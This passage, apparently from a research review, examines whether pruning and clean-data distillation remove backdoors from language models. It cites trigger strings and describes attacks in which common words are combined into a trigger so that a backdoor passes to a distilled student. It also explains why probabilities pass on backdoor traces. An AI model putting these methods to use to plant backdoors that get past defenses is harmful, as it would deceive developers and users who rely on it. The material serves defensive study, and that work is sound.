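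They pruned every backdoored model in five ways: deleting attention heads, deleting feed-forward layers, zeroing the smallest weights in the whole model, zeroing the smallest weights within each layer, and zeroing weights at random. They tested each method at sparsities of 0% (no pruning), 10%, 50% and 90%. They measured ability with MMLU, an exam with four answer options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25. The unpruned models scored about 0.58.

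At 50% sparsity, the backdoor that suppresses refusals seemed to fail before general ability did. Removing attention heads cut its attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing feed-forward layers cut it to 7%, while the MMLU score stayed at about three quarters of its original value. By contrast, Hughes and colleagues judged that the backdoor that makes answers strongly negative in tone declined about as much as ability did.

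"Three quarters" overstates how much the pruned models retain, though, because guessing alone scores 0.25 on MMLU. The last column below counts only the part of the score above guessing and uses 0.58 as the starting point throughout.

| Backdoor and pruning at 50% | Attack success | Share of attack success kept | MMLU after pruning | Share of MMLU above guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attention heads | 21% → 10% | 48% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
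| Refusal, feed-forward layers | 21% → 7% | 33% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| Refusal, individual weights | 21% → 2% | 10% | 0.30 | 15% |
| Sentiment, heads or layers | 46% → 26% | 57% | 0.44 | 58% |

On this scale, the sentiment backdoor and MMLU decline at almost the same rate. The refusal backdoor declines clearly faster than MMLU only when feed-forward layers are removed. The gap is small when attention heads are removed, and zeroing individual weights severely degrades both the refusal backdoor and MMLU.

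The refusal result also starts from a low average of 21%. Hughes and colleagues' strongest refusal backdoors reached between 22% and 82%, depending on the model, so this average must include many that hardly worked. Some of the 21% may not be due to the trigger, because the models with the strongest refusal backdoors answered between 0% and 45% of harmful requests without it. A fall from 21% to 7% could therefore mean that a few strong backdoors stopped working, that many weak ones weakened further, or that the models became worse at answering harmful requests of any kind.

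Testing pruned clean models would help to tell these apart. Pruning can also raise attack success by damaging refusals. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), which is mainly about models built to turn harmful when pruned, notes a modest rise even in models nobody has attacked. If that happened here, pruning weakened the backdoor more than the figures suggest.

The experiment had no recovery training either. A developer who deleted half of a model's feed-forward layers would normally retrain the rest before using it. Retraining on clean data might restore the model's MMLU score but not the backdoor, which would support the first premise, or it might restore both.

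### Scoring a broken model's text

At 90% sparsity, MMLU accuracy fell to 0.24, no better than guessing, while the sentiment backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the backdoor persists, and in some cases grows stronger, as the model degrades, but there is a more mundane explanation.

Their judge for sentiment is another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its instructions define strong negative sentiment as dramatically pessimistic rather than calm, neutral or professional, and it has to answer yes or no. It has no option for text that makes no sense. A model at chance on MMLU may well write garbled, repetitive text, and nobody would call that calm or professional. (The judge for the backdoor that disparages a named person can at least answer "NA" if the response never discusses that person.)

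For refusals, a classifier judges whether the response carries out the harmful request. Garbled text doesn't, so damage to the model lowers this score. The same broken output could therefore make the refusal backdoor look removed and the sentiment backdoor look stronger, which is the pattern Hughes and colleagues found. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), a study of a different defense, uses a scoring rule that would reverse the refusal result. It counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that writes nonsense would score as fully jailbroken.

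The pruned models' false trigger rate would settle how to interpret the rise at 90%. Without it, the rise is weak evidence about where the sentiment backdoor sits in the network. The results at 50% are more informative, but MMLU is an imperfect benchmark for them. Picking one of four answers is easier than writing a page of instructions, so pruning may damage writing sooner.

Another experiment by Hughes and colleagues suggests the opposite, that the sentiment backdoor is more separate than the refusal backdoor. They planted backdoors while penalizing any change in the model's outputs and early internal signals on prompts without the trigger. Sentiment backdoors still worked, with an average attack success rate of about 68%, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the penalty had ruined. Refusal backdoors mostly failed, succeeding about 9% of the time, compared with 39% after similar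 training without the penalty.

A sentiment backdoor can therefore exist with little effect on how the model processes ordinary prompts, as the first premise requires, but a refusal backdoor seems to need changes that affect this processing. The pruning results had suggested that the refusal backdoor was the more separate one. The two experiments measure different things, since a circuit can be small and still active on ordinary prompts, but together they make it hard to tell which backdoor is more separate.

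### Attention heads

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that earlier work found trigger words capture most of the attention in certain attention heads of BERT, a model often used to classify text. If only a few heads respond this way, a defender might be able to disable the backdoor by deleting them.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tried six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune without knowing the trigger. Their BERT model labeled film-review sentences as positive or negative. One backdoor responded to an unusual sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause, and the other to text in the style of the Bible or of poetry. Both were meant to make the model label negative sentences as positive. The pruning methods ranked heads by criteria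 such as the size of their gradients on clean data, their variance or their uncertainty, or removed heads at random. With every method, the researchers checked accuracy during pruning, and their main procedure ended by fine-tuning the pruned model on clean data.

Pruning gave modest gains over fine-tuning alone. With fine-tuning alone, the structural trigger flipped 41.73% of negative sentences, and the best pruning method reduced this to 31.71%. For the stylistic trigger, the best pruning method reduced the rate from 35.37% to 28.11%. Accuracy on clean sentences stayed between about 91% and 93%.

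Most of this improvement can be had without pruning. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, with every head in place, gave 33.35% and 28.22%. A method that removed 20% of the heads in early layers and up to 80% in the deepest ones still left the structural trigger at 37.35%, with clean accuracy at 92.55%. Evidently, BERT could do this task without many of its heads, and the backdoor did not depend on them either. The comparison does not include an untampered BERT. It would also misclassify some of these oddly phrased sentences, so part of the remaining 28% to 38% may be ordinary error.

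The results may be weak because much of the backdoor lies outside the attention heads. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained tiny three-layer models on sequences of positive and negative words, with one positive word as a trigger for negative ones. They then replaced the output of one part of the model at a time with its average. Replacing the output of any one feed-forward layer eliminated the response to the trigger. Replacing the attention output in the second layer did not reduce the response, and replacing it in the first layer made the model incoherent. Lamparth and Reuel conclude from these models and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 that early feed-forward layers, together with the initial encoding of the words, matter most for the backdoor.

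A layer that a backdoor needs may also serve other functions, and the backdoor's location can vary. When Lamparth and Reuel kept the feed-forward layers frozen during the poisoned training, the tiny models still learned a weak backdoor elsewhere, though it took 50% longer. *Backdoor Collapse* reports a similar shift among attention heads. In one poisoned model, disrupting heads in layers 5 and 11 reduced attack success most, but after the researchers planted another backdoor as part of their defense, the critical heads were in layer 7 and partly in layer 4. A fixed rule such as "delete heads in the deepest layers" would therefore remove the critical heads only by luck.

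### Separate but active

The first premise conflates two properties that these experiments show are distinct. A backdoor is separable if someone who knew which parts of the network to remove could disable it and leave ordinary skills intact. It is idle if the parts it depends on do nothing on ordinary data. Pruning by activity works only if the backdoor is both separable and idle.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, give the best example of a backdoor with the first property but not the second. Their method searches for a short string that makes a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average output on harmful requests containing such strings with its average output on normal prompts, and weakens or deletes the neurons that differ most. Across six language models, changing 0.1%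 of the neurons this way cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, and the models kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

So a very small share of a network's neurons can be critical to a backdoor, but those neurons are not idle. The method selects only neurons whose output is positive on normal prompts and larger with the trigger, or whose output changes sign. Pruning that removes the least active neurons may well leave them in place. Even if it deleted half of all neurons, 500 times as many, it could still miss them.

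The neurons may not belong strictly to the planted backdoor either. Hughes and colleagues tried several gradient-guided searches of this general type, which found generic jailbreak strings but never the planted trigger. Li and colleagues don't need the exact trigger, because fragments often work. A Llama 2 model with the trigger "BadMagic" complied with 70% of harmful test requests when they included the full word and 32% when they included only "gic". They also found that inside a backdoored Llama 2 model, harmful requests with the trigger begin to shift toward harmless ones in the middle layers. By the end of the network, they resemble harmless requests more than they resemble harmful requests without the trigger. This suggests that the backdoor is a small switch, which can be separate from the rest of the network, that sends the request down the model's ordinary route for answering questions.

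In *Clean & Compact*, Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) object that earlier pruning defenses for image classifiers do little to shrink the model. Those defenses also needed 1% to 5% of clean data. The paper proposes splitting the weights into components and pruning those that seem most tied to the backdoor, so that one procedure both shrinks the model and removes the backdoor. Because this method targets the backdoor, it gives no reason to expect that compression that ignores backdoors would also remove them.

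The backdoors in Liu and colleagues' original classifiers best fit the premise that backdoors sit in idle neurons. In each case, the attacker used wrong labels to train a conspicuous trigger into a network with plenty of spare neurons, and took no precautions against pruning. A pruning-aware backdoor is designed not to fit the premise, and the clean-label spiking backdoor probably doesn't fit it either, even though it wasn't designed to resist pruning. In language models, refusal backdoors seem to depend on a small mechanism that a defender can disable, but the neurons involved are active on ordinary prompts. The evidence on sentiment backdoors conflicts. Someone who prunes a language model only to save memory therefore can't count on pruning to remove its backdoor.

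## Distillation on clean data as a way to remove backdoors

Pruning starts from the backdoored network, so someone has to find the right parts to delete. Distillation into a newly initialized student can avoid that problem, because if the training text never triggers the backdoor, the teacher's outputs may contain nothing from which the student could learn the backdoor.

### The loss and its gradient

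In logit distillation, the student computes a score z(a), its logit, for every token a, and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)).

The loss from the introduction, with q for the teacher's probabilities, then becomes

loss = −Σ q(a) log π(a) = log Σ exp(z(b)) − Σ q(a) z(a).

The second form follows from the first because the teacher's probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating it with respect to one logit gives

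∂loss/∂z(a) = π(a) − q(a),

the student's probability minus the teacher's. For the three tokens in the introduction's example, the gradient is −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training moves each logit in the opposite direction.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) derives a more general version with a temperature T. Both models divide their logits by T before computing probabilities, and the gradient becomes (π(a) − q(a))/T. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so tokens that the teacher would almost never write have more influence on the student. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001 become 0.854, 0.119 and 0.027.

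The gradient for a weight is the sum, over all tokens and positions, of each of these differences times the weight's effect on that logit. The teacher appears in this sum only through q. Suppose a backdoored teacher and a clean one assign identical probabilities at every position in the training text, and each trains one student. If the two students start with the same weights and see the same text in the same order, they will receive identical updates at every step and end up identical. The loss therefore carries no information about the backdoor, whatever the backdoored teacher would have done with the trigger.

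That conclusion is certain only if the two teachers give identical probabilities, and a well-hidden backdoor guarantees only that they give much the same answers. Suppose the clean teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the backdoored teacher's are 0.699, 0.2 and 0.101. The gradient for the third logit then differs by 0.001, which is negligible at a single position. But if the same shift recurs wherever a certain common word appears, the student can learn it.

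A student can learn to recognize a class missing from its training data through the small probabilities the teacher gives that class on other images. Hinton and colleagues distilled a large handwritten-digit network into a small one, leaving every 3 out of the student's training images. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 test images of a 3. Most of its mistakes came from a low bias term for "3", and raising that term increased its accuracy on 3s to 98.6%. However, a 3 looks somewhat like a 2 or an 8, while an attacker can choose a trigger that resembles nothing in the training data.

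The argument also applies only to students that match the teacher's outputs. In feature distillation, the student also copies the teacher's internal signals, which can differ between two teachers whose outputs agree. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used feature distillation on image classifiers with three kinds of backdoor. Two were designed to transfer to a student by tying the trigger to the teacher's internal signals, and in the students they succeeded on 50% to 96% of triggered images. The third was not designed to transfer and succeeded on 6% to 24%.

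### Suspect model as student or as teacher

Two defenses for image classifiers use distillation, one with the suspect model as the student and the other with it as the teacher. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the student. The defender creates the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on a small set of clean, labeled images. The defender then trains the original on the same images, penalizing differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. An attention map here measures how strongly a layer responds to each part of the image by adding up the squared outputs of all the layer's channels at each position.

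With 5% of the clean training data, Neural Attention Distillation lowered attack success from 99.0% to 7.2% on average over six backdoors, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 37.4%. Fine-Pruning, which had worked well in 2018, left it at 67.0%, and Li and colleagues suspect that the last layer of their network had too few neurons to keep the backdoor separate. With only 1% of the clean data, Neural Attention Distillation left attack success at 35.9%.

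Oddly, the student ends up cleaner than its teacher, which was only fine-tuned. Li and colleagues suggest that because an attention map pools all channels, training can correct backdoor neurons even when clean images don't activate them. This can't be true of a neuron whose output is exactly zero, since the derivative of a square is zero there, but it could be true of neurons that respond weakly. The benefit is also temporary, because after about 20 rounds of training the student starts to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher. The defender therefore has to stop early, once accuracy on held-out images levels off.

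Later tests were less favorable. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method still leaves a non-negligible attack success rate. It proposes a replacement that also matches relations between attention maps.

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the suspect model as the teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on clean images, so the defender doesn't need labels. This is much closer to the argument about the loss, but the student starts as a copy of the suspect model rather than a fresh network. The defender replaces about 20% of the copy's weights with random numbers, from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in some of the deepest.

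The defender has to randomize part of the student because in an exact copy π equals q on every input, so the gradient is zero and training on clean images would change nothing. Random damage makes the student's outputs differ from the teacher's, and distillation then repairs the damage that affects outputs on clean images.

The table shows average attack success over six backdoors in Pang and colleagues' comparison. Every defense had 2,500 clean images. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs.

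| Defense | Needs labels | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 21.3% | 54.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | Yes | 22.6% | 51.8% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Yes | 11.3% | 31.8% |
| Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data | No | 3.7% | 0.5% |

Backdoor Cleansing reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point on each dataset. These results are impressive, but it is hard to say how much distillation contributed to them. Pang and colleagues plotted the student's internal representations before any distillation and found that randomizing the same share of every layer already broke the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen class. It also scrambled the representations of clean images. This suggests that randomization disables the backdoor, and distillation then restores the model's ordinary abilities without restoring the backdoor.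 (A later proposal for language models, unlearning followed by distillation, has the same two steps.) The student also keeps about 80% of the suspect model's weights, so the backdoor could be suppressed rather than removed. Min and colleagues' retraining test would help distinguish these possibilities.

The defense sometimes failed when the clean images came from a different source. When Pang and colleagues used traffic signs to repair CIFAR-10 models, a backdoor whose trigger slightly warps the image kept an attack success rate of 83.9%, although the other five fell below 12%. With photographs from another collection, a backdoor that blends random noise into the image stayed at 61.8%. Adding more of these photographs strengthened the noise backdoor and two other subtle ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that some of the images contain shapes or faint noise that resemble the triggers. If so,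 even unpoisoned data can activate a backdoor, and premise 3 of the compression argument fails.

Both defenses used a student with the same architecture as the suspect model, so the network stayed the same size. Their results therefore concern repairing models more than compressing them.

### Six existing backdoors in Llama 2

De Muri and colleagues provide a baseline for language models. They took six Llama 2 models with backdoors from earlier work, all meant to make the models answer harmful requests when the trigger appeared. They distilled each into a clean Llama 2 Chat model with 7 billion parameters, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions. They then gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests with and without the trigger, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Only a 5, for full compliance, counted as harmful.

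| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| All three of those together | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
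| "SUDO" | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

No student exceeded 6% with the trigger, and in half the cases the trigger did not raise the student's rate. De Muri and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors don't reliably transfer through distillation on clean data. They attribute this to trigger words that are rare or absent in Alpaca.

Five of the six teachers had only weak backdoors to pass on, however. Their attack success was between 10% and 37%, and some of that would have happened without the trigger. The teacher that reacts to any one of three words was only 5.3 percentage points more harmful with a trigger than without, so its student could have inherited half the effect undetected. For "Discussing OpenAI", the gap was 16 points in the teacher and 3 in the student. The student may have inherited about a fifth of the backdoor, or its gap may be noise, since a gap this size has a standard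 error of roughly 1.5 points with 300 requests. The evidence that distillation removed the backdoor is better for "BadMagic" and for the three words together, where the teachers had gaps of 21 and 31 points and the students had none.

The "SUDO" teacher is the only one with a strong backdoor, and its gap of 81 points shrank to less than one in its student. We can tell from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, that this student did learn from its teacher. The unmodified Llama 2 scores 0.46 and the "SUDO" teacher 0.38. After distillation, the "SUDO" student also scored 0.38, while the students of the other five teachers stayed at 0.45 or 0.46 after the same training on the same instructions. So the student picked up its teacher's weakness on exams but not its backdoor. This is good evidence that a strong backdoor can fail to transfer, but it covers only one backdoor.

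The student also failed to inherit behavior that its teacher showed without the trigger. When the trigger was absent, the teacher answered 12.7% of harmful requests and the student answered 1.3%. Alpaca consists mostly of harmless instructions, so the teacher's handling of harmful requests probably had little effect on the training. The student also started as Llama 2 Chat, which its developers had already trained to refuse, so the low figures may partly show how well those refusals survive training on Alpaca. A backdoor with another aim would not have to overcome those refusals and might transfer more easily.

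### Stronger teachers

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested such a backdoor with much stronger teachers. The teachers refused requests containing the trigger, however harmless, at least 98.5% of the time. Three of the triggers were the rare strings "BadMagic", 86465 and 19152. The students were clean models from the same families as their teachers and no larger. They learned to match the teacher's probabilities on 3,000 ordinary questions, without seeing examples of the backdoor. The table gives refusal rates across the three rare triggers.

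| Student | Teacher | With trigger, before distillation | With trigger, after | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0–1% | 6.5–11% | 3–4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5–1.5% | 10.5–17% | 2.5–3.5% |
| Gemma-2B | Gemma-4B | 2.5–6% | 17–27% | 3% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 4–5.5% | 41.5–46% | 3–4% |

These students inherited part of the backdoor, and a student the same size as its teacher inherited the most. The teachers' probabilities on ordinary questions must therefore have contained some trace of the backdoor. Students trained only on the teachers' written answers stayed near their starting rates, which also suggests that the backdoor was passed on through the probabilities.

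It is unclear what the trace was, because the experiment did not include strings that resemble the triggers. The students may have learned to refuse any question containing a strange string, not only those containing "BadMagic". Most of the figures also come from a single training run.

Another experiment seems to contradict this one, but its tests could have missed an inherited backdoor. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) also planted refusal backdoors triggered by a rare string. They measured selectivity, which compares refusals after the trigger with refusals after other odd strings. When no training prompt contained the trigger, the students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in three model families. But a student that refuses after every odd string also has a selectivity of zero. Sumit and colleagues also counted a refusal only if it began with the exact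 sentence they had planted. When Mansurov and colleagues tried a similar rule, requiring the planted sentence word for word, every student scored 0%, including one that a language-model judge found refusing 85.5% of the time, because the students had learned to refuse in their own words.

### Conditions for a clean student

Distillation on clean data reliably keeps a backdoor out of the student only if the data don't contain the trigger, the teacher's probabilities don't contain a trace of the backdoor, and the student is clean to begin with. A developer can rarely confirm all three conditions.

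A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't search the data for it. De Muri and colleagues knew their triggers, and found words from them in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Even that level may not be safe. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of at least 31.7% in students when 0.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger. An Alpaca instruction that mentions "2024" is less dangerous than those prompts if the request is harmless, because a clean teacher and a backdoored one would both answer it.

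To check the teacher's probabilities for a trace, someone would need a clean version of the same teacher for comparison, which people who download a suspect model usually don't have. Fu and colleagues confirmed that such differences matter when they averaged away the difference between the teacher's predictions on prompts with and without the trigger, and the backdoor almost stopped transferring. An attacker can also create a trace on purpose, as De Muri and colleagues did by building triggers out of common words.

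The student's starting weights are the easiest of these to control, but some common pipelines start from weights that may already contain part of the backdoor. This can happen when a developer prunes the suspect model and uses what is left as the student. Wherever the pruned model already matches its teacher on clean text, the gradient is zero, so those examples don't change the weights. Starting from another developer's model avoids this, but logit distillation is simplest when teacher and student share a vocabulary, so developers tend to pick both from the same family. If the same untrusted party supplied both models, the student may have the backdoor before distillation begins.

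## Backdoors that reach the student without the full trigger appearing

By choosing the trigger's words carefully, an attacker can create traces that let a backdoor pass through clean data. Such traces can also arise by accident, and a student that started from the same weights as its teacher is especially likely to pick up accidental ones.

### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues assume that an attacker can guess which public dataset people will use for distillation. The trigger in their attack, T-MTB, is a combination of three words that are individually common in that dataset but rarely occur together. For Alpaca, the words are "given", "following" and "sentence". They occur 5,425, 4,585 and 3,792 times individually, but only 128 times together.

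De Muri and colleagues plant the backdoor by scattering the three words through an instruction and pairing it with the unwanted answer. They also remove from the clean examples every instruction that contains any of the words. The words therefore appear only with unwanted answers during this training, so each word probably becomes weak evidence to the teacher that such an answer should follow.

A made-up example shows how weak evidence could add up. Suppose the backdoor makes the teacher answer in French. The log-odds of a French answer are −7 with no trigger words present, and each trigger word adds 3.

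| Trigger words in the instruction | Log-odds of French | Probability of French |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0.1% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |

When only one of the three trigger words is present, the teacher still nearly always answers in English, but it is about 20 times more likely than usual to answer in French. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities can learn the effect of each word separately. If the effects also add up in the student, it will answer in French when all three words appear, even if it never saw them together.

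In the tests below, the attacker chose words from Alpaca and the user distilled on Alpaca. When the trigger was present, the teachers produced the unwanted behavior 83% to 99% of the time.

| Teacher → student | Harmful answers, no trigger | Harmful answers, trigger | French, no trigger | French, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% | 49.7% |
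| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 5.1% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 68.6% |

(The two Llama pairs have identical figures for French, which may be a coincidence or a copying slip.)

The French backdoor transferred well to every student, including Mistral, which comes from a different developer than its teacher. It is less clear whether the backdoor for harmful answers transferred. The Mistral student answered about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so its refusals are weak but it shows no sign of a backdoor. The Qwen student answered 45.3% without the trigger and 18 percentage points more with it.

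Distillation on harmless data can weaken refusals even when the teacher has no backdoor. Llama students of a clean teacher answered about 10% of harmful requests after distillation on Alpaca and about 20% after distillation on mathematics problems. The same control for the Qwen and Mistral students would show how much of their harmfulness came from the backdoored teacher.

Some of the Llama results also look weaker against this control. When the attacker chose words from Alpaca but the user distilled on ShareGPT, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, the student answered 7.8% of harmful requests with the trigger and 2.2% without it. The trigger had an effect, but a student of a clean teacher answered 9% without any trigger, so the backdoored student was no more dangerous than an ordinary one. When the attacker drew words from Alpaca, ShareGPT and a programming dataset, the student distilled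 on ShareGPT answered 59.9% with the trigger.

The student's training settings also affect attack success. Training the student with LoRA and a high learning rate raised attack success on Alpaca from 23.9% to 48.2%. (LoRA trains a small add-on to each weight matrix instead of the matrix itself.) The student's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58.

To test whether single words carry the backdoor, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the three trigger words, then gradually put these instructions back. Attack success rose as the instructions returned, for both harmful answers and French. The 128 instructions containing the full trigger might have explained this, so the researchers also restored the instructions in order, starting with those that contained all three words, then two, then one. Most of the transfer came from instructions with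 just one of the words. The ShareGPT backdoor also transferred, although its full trigger ("business", "python" and "return") never occurs in that dataset.

One result doesn't fit this explanation. When the trigger was a single word, the backdoor transferred poorly, even though every instruction containing that word contained the full trigger.

Earlier attacks of this kind targeted classifiers. Ge and colleagues (2021) attacked image classifiers by training stand-in students and adjusting the trigger until it survived distillation into them. Cheng and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach for text classifiers. Both attacks required the attacker to know the distillation data, whereas T-MTB often needs only a dataset in the same language or on similar subjects.

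### Probabilities and sampled text

All of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues tested whether students could also pick up a backdoor from the teacher's text. They planted refusal backdoors with a composite trigger of their own ("name", "difference" and "many") and with the three rare strings described earlier. The students trained on either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, or 3,000 requests to continue a list of numbers. With each dataset, they learned from either the teacher's text or its probabilities.

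The table shows how often students refused harmless prompts that contained the composite trigger.

| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2% | 2% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

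Students that learned from text refused about 1% of the time on average, about as often as before distillation. Students that learned from probabilities on Dolly questions refused 57.5% of the time on average.

The highest figures may overstate how precisely the students learned the trigger. Scattering three words through a prompt makes it ungrammatical, as in "Create many a website name blog difference post about global warming", and many students replied that they didn't understand the question. The original models answered such prompts, so the students did learn something from their teachers. But as with the rare strings, they may have learned a broader rule, here to refuse any garbled prompt.

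A calculation shows why probabilities pass on so much more. Suppose that when the prompt contains a common word, a clean teacher gives a token a probability of 0.001, a backdoored teacher gives it 0.01, and the student still gives it 0.001. In logit distillation, the gradient for that token's logit is 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009 at every such position, so training on each position raises the logit slightly.

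In sequence distillation, the student trains only on the token that the teacher generated. In 99 cases out of 100, the teacher does not generate the token in question, and the gradient on that token's logit is 0.001, which lowers the logit slightly. When it does, the gradient is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999. The average is still −0.009, but the standard deviation is now about 0.1, eleven times the size of the average. The gradient must be averaged over about 120 positions for the noise to fall to the size of the signal, and over about 1,100 for it to fall to a third of that size. In a sample of 100 positions, there is a 37% chance that the token never appears.

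Text therefore carries the same signal as probabilities, but with much more noise. Text may have failed to transfer the backdoor in these experiments partly because there were few examples. If the teacher always writes its most likely token, the signal disappears unless two tokens are so close in probability that the backdoor changes which one comes first. Fu and colleagues also transfer a backdoor through probabilities, in on-policy distillation, but some of their prompts contain the trigger.

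Mansurov and colleagues contrast the backdoors with knowledge of exam questions, which did pass through text. They trained teachers either on graduate-level science questions from GPQA, including the test questions, or on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, an easier science exam. They then distilled the teachers on number lists or Dolly questions, with no exam questions in the data.

On GPQA, students that learned from text gained an average of 3.2 points from number lists and 4.8 from Dolly answers. The test has only 198 questions, so these gains are about six and ten questions. The smaller Qwen student gained 3.5 points from number lists from the teacher that had seen the exam, but it also gained 2.0 points from a clean teacher's lists.

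The ARC results are stronger for Qwen. The smaller student rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on number lists from the exam-trained teacher, and fell to 47.4% after training on lists from the clean teacher. Gemma-2B gained less than half a point from text, although its teacher scored 11 points higher, so it had room to improve. Exam knowledge evidently passes through text more easily than these backdoors do, but the evidence comes mostly from one model family and single training runs.

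### Subliminal learning

The number lists come from an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who discovered what they call subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. After discarding answers that contained anything but numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy then named owls as its favorite animal more often. Code and written reasoning can also carry such preferences, but the effect mostly disappears when the teacher and student come from different base models.

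Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that partly explains this. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ_T, that lowers some loss. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the distillation inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

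Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T,

and the overlap between the two steps is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves in a direction opposed to the teacher's. If the steps are small enough, the student's loss on the teacher's original task can't rise, whatever the distillation inputs are. The proof depends on the shared starting point because it uses the same J for both models.

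This bound is weak because the overlap can be zero. Suppose a model has two weights, and its output on the distillation inputs is 0.1 times the first weight plus the second. If the teacher raises the first weight by 1, the student's step is η × (0.01, 0.1), so it moves ten times as far along the second weight, which the teacher never changed. If the output didn't depend on the first weight, the student would learn nothing from the teacher's change. One could not have predicted from the theorem alone that training on number lists would pass on a teacher's love of owls.

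Still, the theorem rules out the plausible outcome that training a student to imitate a teacher on one kind of input makes the two less alike on another. This guarantee does not cover models with different starting weights.

The theorem also covers only a single training step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the language-model experiments train the student for many steps on text that the researchers have sampled and filtered. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee can also fail once the teacher has moved far from the starting point it shares with the student.

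In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked whether the overlap lasts through a full training run. They used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognize digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognized an average of 55% of real digits over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

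The student's training gradient was almost perpendicular to the gradient for recognizing digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs about as well as before. The tiny overlap was therefore enough for the student to learn to recognize digits, because it was in the same direction on most steps.

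Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) add in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that a student network of this kind learns about digits only to the extent that its responses to digits and to the distillation inputs depend on the same weights in related ways. For a backdoor, this would mean that the responses to the trigger and to ordinary prompts have to share weights.

### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

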